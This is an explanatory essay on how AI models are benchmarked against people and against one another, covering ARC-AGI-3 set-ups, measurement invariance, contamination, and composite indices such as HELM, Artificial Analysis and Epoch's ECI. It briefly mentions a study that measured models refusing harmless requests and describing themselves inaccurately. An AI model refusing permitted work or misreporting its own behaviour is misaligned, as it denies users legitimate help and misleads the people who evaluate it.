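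Astra at maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the same kind of set-up.

The argument for preserving the reasoning is that developers train and sell their models to work that way. OpenAI noticed that the standard software made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game again on every turn and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth of the previous amount.

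The argument against allowing extra software around a model is that the software can contain the solution. The technical report describes a set-up that researchers built by hand after studying a few public games. This set-up raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% mostly reflected the researchers' understanding of that kind of game.

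In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, rules out software designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result for ARC-AGI-3, with labels.

Preserved reasoning seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people. Participants in the human study could remember their thinking from the previous move but had no scratch pad. The standard set-up roughly reverses this, giving a model written notes but none of its earlier reasoning. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

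Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be separable, and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. They admit the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To address this, they propose giving human participants the same tools. That works for a calculator or a search engine, but it is harder to see a human equivalent for a million words of perfectly retained context.

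### Whether a score means the same thing

Placing a system on a human scale assumes that its score reflects the same ability as a person's. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. If $X$ stands for the test scores, $\xi$ for the ability and $g$ for the group a test taker belongs to, a test is invariant when

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level of ability $y$ and every group, where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In other words, once someone's ability is known, their group says nothing more about how they will score.

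In a simple linear model, the score on item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

with an intercept $\alpha_i$, a loading $\lambda_i$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$. Full invariance requires all of these to be the same in both groups. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

Suppose that people's scores on a test follow $50 + 10\xi$, where $\xi$ is ability in standard deviations and there is no noise, while AI models' scores follow $70 + 10\xi$ because the models saw similar questions in training. The loadings are equal, so a 10-point gap reflects the same difference in ability between two models as between two people. But at $\xi = 0$, a model scores 70 and a person scores 50, so human norms would place the model two standard deviations too high. If the models' scores followed $50 + 2\xi$ instead, the test would understate the differences among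 models.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue against reading a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait without first checking that it measures that trait. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

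For example, in one item on a personality questionnaire, people say whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for about 36% of the variance in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variance.

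A human-looking average on a questionnaire proves little when many of the items are reverse-scored. People's averages on such questionnaires tend to be near the middle of the scale, and a model can land there by giving every item the same answer. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3.

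The comparison of loadings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 470 people differ from one another in lasting ways, whereas a hundred runs of GPT-4 differ only because of chance and the model's earlier answers. One person who filled in the questionnaire a hundred times might also produce low loadings. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and they list the proper unit of measurement among the field's unsolved problems.

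### Personality questionnaires and ability tests

A model's answers to a questionnaire about itself may have little to do with how it behaves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether the problem comes from using human traits. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five very reliable factors.

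Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour and had 151 people rate some of them. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with those ratings at only 0.09 on average. People and AI judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.51, so there were real differences in behaviour. Questions designed for language models did not fix the mismatch, which suggests that much of the trouble with personality tests comes from self-report, and shows that AI-specific tests can fail in the same way as human ones.

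Unlike personality tests, ability tests don't rely on self-report. A model may call itself inventive when it isn't, but a grader can check whether its proof is correct. The personality results are therefore weak evidence against giving AI systems exams, IQ tests or the neuropsychological tests that clinicians use with patients.

Ability tests also have invariance problems. Sühr and colleagues cite work showing that changing the order of the answer options can lower models' accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark, and that models do better when the right answer is a common string of text. They also point out that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, yet a US judge has sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool had made up. A person who passes the bar exam is unlikely to invent cases, but a passing score doesn't support the same prediction about a model.

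One way to defend human comparisons is to treat them only as claims about performance. A system can outscore 90% of adults on certain tasks whether or not it uses the same ability they do. This fits the approach of Burnell and colleagues, who define their faculties by what a system accomplishes. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative, and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

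Invariance is essential when someone uses the score to predict performance on other tasks, which is the main reason to measure a faculty. Evaluators can partly check for it by testing whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for a model. A model that scores at medal level on olympiad problems but misreads clocks fails that check, and a single point on a human scale can't describe its ability.

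Tests designed only for AI would avoid these problems, but they couldn't show whether a system can do what people can do. Sühr and colleagues are right about claims that a model has a human trait, but their slogan is broader than their argument supports. Their argument is not a reason to stop giving AI systems the same tasks as people.

### Contamination and chance

Contamination occurs when a system has already seen the test or something very like it. Like the invented 70-point intercept, it breaks invariance by raising scores without raising ability. The ARC-AGI-3 report gives an example from the benchmark's predecessors, which use grids of numbered colours. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green, although nobody had told it the colour code. The puzzles were evidently well represented in its training data.

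Keeping the test secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, when the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on this kind of game, though it can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came out after the format was public, whereas the people in ARC Prize's study knew nothing about it beforehand.

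ARC Prize checks for leaks by tracking the gap between scores on its public games and on the 55 unpublished ones it uses to test commercial models. This gap is a less reliable sign of a leak because ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which games are harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the later testing policy describes the public games as harder.

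Chance also affects scores, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. ARC Prize runs each setting only once. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% with low effort and 38.6% with medium effort. Low effort may halve the score, but without repeated runs, chance could also explain the drop.

The headline figures are also the best results from six effort settings. The average across all six is 44.7% in the standard set-up and 98.3% with preserved reasoning, so picking the best result made a large difference only in the standard set-up.

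The choice of games also makes the scores uncertain. If Astra scored either 0% or 100% on each of the 55 unpublished games, its 62.7% average would give a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 75% for its average on new games of the same kind. Even a system with a perfect score on all 55 games might fail one new game in twenty.

Such errors add up when a verdict depends on all ten faculties. Suppose a system's true ability is one typical measurement error above the human median in every faculty. It has an 84% chance of scoring above the median in any one of them, but only an 18% chance of doing so in all ten, if the errors are independent. An evaluator who applied the rule strictly would usually conclude, wrongly, that the system was below the median in at least one faculty. Longer tests and repeated runs would reduce the error, and both are easier to arrange for a machine than for a person.

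## How evaluation suites group skills and compute an overall score

Most published suites compare AI models with one another rather than with people. An evaluator picks benchmarks, sorts them into categories and combines the results into one overall score. Suites use different formulas for this, which can affect which model ranks first.

### HELM and the mean win rate

Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) in 2022. They organised it by scenario, meaning a task in a particular setting, such as summarising news articles or judging whether a film review is positive. Before its release, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios, and some well-known models had not been tested on any of the same ones. The Stanford team tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised the average to 96%.

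The scenarios used different measures, and nobody can sensibly average a summarisation score with a percentage of correct answers. HELM therefore ranked models by how often they beat one another. With $M$ models and $K$ scenarios, the mean win rate of model $i$ is

$$W_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{number of other models that } i \text{ beats on scenario } k}{M-1}.$$

This formula needs no common unit, but a model's result depends on which other models are in the table, as an invented example shows.

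| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 90 | 33% | 78% |
| B | 81 | 81 | 50 | 67% | 67% |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70 | | 44% |
| D | 55 | 55 | 65 | | 11% |

When only A and B are compared, B ranks higher because it wins two of the three tests. Adding C and D puts A ahead, even though A's and B's scores stay the same. The win rate also counts each of B's one-point leads on the first two tests the same as A's 40-point lead on the third.

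Ignoring ties, the win rates in any such table average 50%, so they can't show whether models as a group have improved. In 2025 the Stanford team launched HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that puts scores from five benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them instead of using win rates.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard and chance correction

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023 to 2025. The first version averaged raw percentages. This flattered models on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns marks. The second version, from June 2024, rescaled each score so that chance became 0 and a perfect result stayed at 100:

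$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

Scores at or below chance counted as 0. The overall score was the plain average of six rescaled scores: following instructions (IFEval), mixed reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), competition mathematics (the hardest part of MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

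GPQA has four answer options per question, so chance is 25%. MMLU-Pro has up to ten, so chance is about 10%. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, a model with 40% on both gets 20 on GPQA and 33 on MMLU-Pro, which better reflects how much it knows. In item response theory, this correction removes the guessing parameter $c$ and leaves the part of the curve that depends on ability.

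Chance correction also changes how much each test counts. An extra percentage point on GPQA adds 1.33 rescaled points, compared with 1 on a test with written answers. Random guessers also score slightly above 0 on average, because the rule raises negative rescaled scores to 0 and keeps positive ones.

Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025 because it was concerned that ageing tests would encourage developers to improve the wrong things. No single leaderboard replaced it, and developers and journalists now often quote one of two composite scores, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

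### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and publishes a weighted average. Version 5.0 came out in October 2026, and a November update, 5.0.1, only regraded one benchmark. The index has nine benchmarks in four categories, each weighted 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
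| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line work | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
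| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% |

If $s_b$ is a model's score on benchmark $b$ and $w_b$ is the weight in the table, the index is

$$I = \sum_b w_b\, s_b.$$

The machine-learning writer Raschka lists the category scores of the model Mistral Large 4 as 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

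One component is not a percentage at all. On AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation, and check each submission against a list of requirements. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort fixed at 1000. It then converts the rating to a score:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000},$$

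with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. GPT-5.5 therefore gets 25, and every extra 100 Elo points add 5 to the component and 0.75 to the index. The choice of range is a hidden weight. If the scale ran from 500 to 1500 instead, the same difference in quality would count twice as much.

Like HELM's win rates, Elo ratings can shift when new models are added. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by freezing the rating it uses in the index when it adds each model. Raschka notes that the published rating can keep changing, so a model's category scores may no longer average exactly to its total.

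AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, one for accuracy (10% of the index) and one for avoiding hallucinations (5%). A model that declined every question would get only the 5%.

Several of the benchmarks score more strictly than the index that combines them. A task in AutomationBench-AA earns no credit if the model breaks a guardrail, which is a condition it was supposed to leave intact, and a change in FrontierCode earns no credit if it fails any essential check. In the index, however, a high physics score can offset a low score caused by broken guardrails.

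Small differences in the total are not very informative because some of the benchmarks have few tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, Terminal-Bench-Science has 70, and the physics subset has 40. If a model passes about half the tasks in each benchmark, and always passes or always fails a given task, the choice of tasks alone gives its total a standard error of about 1.5 points, before including any error from AA-Briefcase. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both attempt the same tasks.

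In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### How revisions change the scores

Artificial Analysis has replaced most of the benchmarks in its index since the index began in January 2024. The main reason is saturation, meaning that the best models all score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. In January 2026, version 4.0 dropped three older tests of mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Although no model had got worse, the highest score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported.

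Changing the graders can be enough to change the overall score. The Decoder gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 at its release in July. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced newer AI graders and an updated version of one test, and Opus 5 then scored 63.

The largest effect on a ranking came in September, when Artificial Analysis revised the index twice in about a week. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, gives the two leading models' scores under each version.

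| Version | Main changes | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed GPQA Diamond | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | Newer Terminal-Bench, and AutomationBench-AA in place of a banking test | 53 | 53 |

Fable's five-point lead disappeared although neither model had changed. When it announced version 4.3, Artificial Analysis said that it was bringing forward some changes planned for version 5, and that each was justified on its own merits. One benefit was greater use of private test sets, which developers can't train on. Their share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3.

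These seem good reasons for revising an index, and a saturated test has to be removed at some point. But comparing Fable 5.1's 53 in September with Fable 5.2's 65 in November doesn't measure progress, because the two scores come from different sets of tests. The overall score also doesn't show differences in strengths. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, but Fable was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra was better at command-line software work and workflow automation.

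The weights have also changed. The Agents category, which version 5 renamed Knowledge Work, made up 25% of the index in January, 34% in June and 25% again in October. With June's weights, Mistral Large 4's four category scores would average 27.2 instead of 26.05.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to handle changes of this kind. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can score a model that hasn't been tested on all of them. The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind.

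The method applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. As with single items, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the observed scores likely. It has no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it.

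Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model took both tests, scoring 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's capability is 22 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 36 points more difficult than the easy one. Because the old and new models each scored 50% on their own test, the new model is also 36 points more capable than the old one.

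Links are weakest when scores are near the ends of a test's range. If the third model had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the estimated gap would grow from 36 points to 43. A change from 50% to 55% would add only 2 points. For this reason, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

#### Fixing the scale

The equation depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch settles the matter by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If $C$ is a model's capability on the raw scale of the fit, then

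$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}.$$

In its questions and answers about the index, Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That property comes from the chosen equation more than from the data. Someone could replace every capability and difficulty with $x_m = e^{C_m}$ and $d_b = e^{D_b}$ and write the expected score as

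$$\frac{x_m^{\alpha_b}}{x_m^{\alpha_b} + d_b^{\alpha_b}}.$$

The predictions are identical, but each equal step in $C$ now multiplies $x$ by the same factor. We can't tell from benchmark scores alone which version has the "real" units.

Comparing ECI scores with an outside measure can help readers interpret them. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. If this relation still held, the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would correspond to a time horizon about nine times as long.

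#### Predictions for two benchmarks

Epoch assigns the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the original set of grid puzzles. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. GPT-5 is at 150 on the same scale, so its exponent for WeirdML is 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. For ARC-AGI, the exponent is 0.97 and the expected score is 72%.

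| Model | ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.6 | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 84% | 99% |

The value for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a July issue of The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which also lists the model's actual WeirdML score of 88.8%. That is about ten points higher than the curve predicts. One number per model can't reproduce every score, so Epoch's fit includes a separate amount of noise for each benchmark.

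GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly led the ECI in July, 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. At that level, 0.6 points correspond to less than one percentage point on WeirdML.

#### The latest values

When Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* was published, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on one composite, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Artificial Analysis's composite had put Fable five points ahead of Astra when Astra came out, so the two composites ranked these models in opposite orders.

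Epoch also computes separate values for mathematics and software engineering. These are on the same scale as the general ECI, so Astra's 170 for mathematics means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An ECI value places a model relative to other models and to benchmarks. Determining whether the model is good enough for a job requires a separate test like Hong's.

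### Missing, saturated and replaced benchmarks

The table compares the three ways of computing a score.

| | Mean win rate | Average of scores | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing score | The model's win rate covers fewer scenarios | The average covers different tests for different models | The fit uses whatever scores exist |
| Saturated benchmark | A lead of 0.1 points still counts as a full win | Top models get nearly the same marks | It has little influence on strong models' values |
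| Replaced benchmark | Rankings can change | Evaluators have to retest older models | All values can shift slightly |
| Comparison over time | A model's score falls as better ones join | Valid only within one version | Valid if the links between benchmarks are good |

Missing scores distort a plain average most. A model that scores 80%, 60% and 40% on three tests averages 60%, but if its developer leaves out the worst result, the average rises to 70%. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by running every test itself. In the ECI, the same three scores could all fit a model with a capability score of 150 if the tests had difficulties of 136, 146 and 154 and slopes of 0.1. Leaving out the third result would then hardly change the model's capability score, because the test's difficulty accounts for the low result.

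That protection fails when the missing result is unexpected. If the model scored 20% on the third test, including that result would lower its value, so leaving it out would hide a weakness. Epoch acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores, and partly corrects for this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

Saturated tests cause fewer problems in the ECI because Epoch doesn't set their weights by hand. If benchmarks are equally noisy, the information that a benchmark gives about a model is roughly proportional to $\alpha_b^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's expected score. For a model with an ECI of 145, ARC-AGI gives about seven times as much information as WeirdML. For GPT-6 Astra, which should get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI, it gives only two-thirds as much as WeirdML. ARC-AGI can stay in the index because it is still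 useful for measuring older models.

Perfect scores are still a problem because the curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch treats them as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 46. The choice between 99.9% and 99% is arbitrary, but it affects the results, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

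New data can also change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose the raw fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1, GPT-5 at 3 and a newer model at 5, which gives the newer model an ECI of 170. If further results raise GPT-5 to 3.2, the newer model's ECI drops to about 166, because GPT-5 is fixed at 150. Epoch reports a 90% range for each model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives better-justified ranges as a main reason for the current statistical method.

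Two indices that use the same equation aren't necessarily comparable. Anthropic internally uses a modified version of Epoch AI's software with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Too few of these overlap with the public set to link the two scales firmly, so an internal score of 160 may represent a different level of capability from a public score of 160.

The ECI is better for tracking progress over several years, while the Artificial Analysis index is easier to interpret on a given day because anyone can see what went into it. The ECI's continuity depends on assuming that one capability explains every score. That assumption works fairly well for language models but fails when people are included on the same scale. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models find ARC-AGI harder, so no single set of difficulty estimates can fit both groups.

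The same assumption reduces the influence of skills that correlate weakly with the others. If models' scores on a memory test varied for reasons unrelated to their other scores, the fit would give the test a shallow slope, and the test would hardly affect the ECI. In *A Definition of AGI*, memory storage counts for 10 points regardless of how it correlates with the other skills.

### Whether the category labels rest on evidence

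The Artificial Analysis categories look more like a sensible way to organize tests than a set of separate skills. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is in Coding and Terminal-Bench-Science is in Science, although both require a model to complete tasks at a command line. GDP.pdf was in General in September and moved to Knowledge Work in October. HLE-Diamond consists of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, all of which count as General.

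The ability to work through code and commands also affects scores well outside the Coding category. A model needs it for FrontierCode and both Terminal-Bench tests, and its main tool on AA-Briefcase runs code. Together these tests make up 55% of the index. A model that lacked this skill would score low in Coding, Science and Knowledge Work, and a reader of its profile might conclude that it had three weaknesses rather than one.

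HELM Capabilities measures each capability with one benchmark, using GPQA for reasoning and MMLU-Pro for general knowledge. Because each category has no second test for comparison, no analysis of the scores can show whether a benchmark measures the capability it is labeled with.

Artificial Analysis has enough tests to check roughly whether Coding is a real grouping. If it is, Terminal-Bench 4.0 should correlate more closely with FrontierCode than with Terminal-Bench-Science. If the format matters more than the subject, the opposite should hold. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Cartography* that treating each benchmark on the older Open LLM Leaderboard as a separate skill understates how closely the benchmarks are related.

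Some evidence supports separating mathematics from software engineering. Astra led Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index but trailed it by three points in software engineering, which would be unlikely if the two domains measured exactly the same thing without error. However, Epoch needs only two informative benchmarks to give a model a domain value, so the particular tests could explain part of the gap.

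Labels can also rest on evidence about work rather than abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes six indices that Artificial Analysis has published for industries such as law, finance and healthcare. Artificial Analysis takes the skills from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and weights them by how often each one comes up in the industry. This makes the legal index relevant to a law firm, whether or not its tests share an underlying legal ability. But it gives little reason to conclude that a model with a high score has such an ability and will do well on legal tasks unlike those in the tests.

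## What different averaging rules do to an uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 at 90% for knowledge, 100% for reading and writing, 100% for mathematics, 70% for reasoning, 40% for working memory, 0% for memory storage, 40% for memory retrieval, 40% for vision, 60% for hearing and 30% for speed. The arithmetic mean is 57%. A system with 57% in every domain would have the same mean, although it could form new memories and GPT-5 could not. Whether the two deserve the same score depends on how far strength in one domain may offset weakness in another, which is called compensation.

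### Power means and compensation

A family of averages called power means controls compensation with a single number, the exponent $p$. For $n$ domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean with exponent $p$ is the arithmetic mean when $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. As $p$ goes to negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. For GPT-5's ten scores at $p = 0.5$, the square roots average 7.0, and squaring that gives 49%.

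| Rule | Exponent | All ten domains | Without memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57% | 63% |
| | 0.5 | 49% | 61% |
| | 0.25 | 39% | 59% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 53% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0% | 30% |

The last column shows that one domain causes nearly all of the collapse. GPT-5's other nine scores range from 30% to 100%, yet their geometric mean is only five points below their arithmetic mean.

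The exponent $p$ determines how many points in one domain make up for a point lost in another. For small changes, a one-point loss in a domain with score $a$ requires a gain of $(b/a)^{1-p}$ points in a domain with score $b$ to keep the mean unchanged. If GPT-5 lost a point in speed, where it scores 30%, it would need one more point in knowledge, where it scores 90%, to keep its arithmetic mean. With memory storage left out so that the other means aren't zero, it would need about three points to keep its geometric mean and nine to keep its harmonic mean. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe the usual practice of averaging benchmark scores as following "unspoken utilitarian principles", since only the total matters and not how it is spread.

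### When the ranking reverses

Two hypothetical systems are tested in three domains. Spiky scores 90, 90 and 10, and Steady scores 60 in all three. Spiky has the higher arithmetic mean, 63 to 60, but the lower geometric mean, 43 to 60. They tie under a power mean with an exponent of about 0.79, where 1 gives the arithmetic mean and 0 the geometric mean. Steady therefore ranks higher even if the rule only modestly limits how much high scores can make up for low ones.

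*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) compares several models on 17 benchmarks, using scores from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 to 56.5, but a lower geometric mean, 39.7 to 42.3. The reversal depends on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 also leads on the geometric mean, 46 to 43.

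The geometric mean responds to ratios, so small differences between low scores can change it a lot. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard contest problems, Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. That 0.6-point gap, which could easily be chance, affects the geometric comparison over eight times as much as GPT-5.1's lead of 88.1% to 83.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond.

The geometric mean also depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose an evaluator replaces the third test with an easier one, on which Spiky and Steady both score 40 points higher. Spiky now has 90, 90 and 50, and Steady has 60, 60 and 100. Spiky now has the higher geometric mean, 74 to 71, although the gap between their arithmetic means hasn't changed.

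*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates these problems of scale from the problem of compensation. Even when a legal score and a quantitative score both run from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.05 may not be the same amount of improvement in each. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the range of performance that the scale covers. The 10% for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI* is the value of going from nothing to that scheme's pass marks, and it would mean something different if full marks required original research.

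### The coherence-based measure

To stop a high total from hiding a severe weakness, Fourati averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\, dp.$$

GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The GPT-5 result uses the first version of its domain scores, which total 58%. Using the corrected scores would lower the 24% by only about a point.

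GPT-5's zero for memory storage matters much more. If any score is zero, every power mean with an exponent of 0 or below is also zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, describing it as a minimal detectable competence. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16%, and its coherence score from 22 to 24%. With a floor of 1%, the coherence score would be 36%. The choice of floor is arbitrary. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, uses one billionth, which would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 8%.

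The measure is also extremely sensitive to the first sign of ability in a domain where a model had scored zero. Suppose GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage by remembering a phone number from one session to the next. Its total would rise from 58 to 59%, but its coherence score would double, from 24 to 49%. Remembering one phone number seems unlikely to bring it that much closer to general intelligence. A further rise to 30% for memory storage, which Fourati simulates, would add only about six more points to the coherence score.

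Fourati defends the exponent range as moderate, since the minimum ignores every improvement except in the weakest domain and the arithmetic mean hides severe weaknesses. But this argument doesn't favor −1 to 1 over other moderate ranges. GPT-5 averages 46% over exponents from 0 to 1 and about 1% over exponents from −1 to 0, so its 24% over the full range is roughly midway between two very different scores. Fourati calls exponents of −0.5 and −1 excessively punitive when used alone, yet half of the range the measure averages over is negative.

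Fourati supports GPT-5's 24% by comparing it with the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. Those results are closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. The comparison is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers choose how hard to make it. Epoch AI's index implies a score of 59% for GPT-5 on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, which would support the arithmetic mean just as well.

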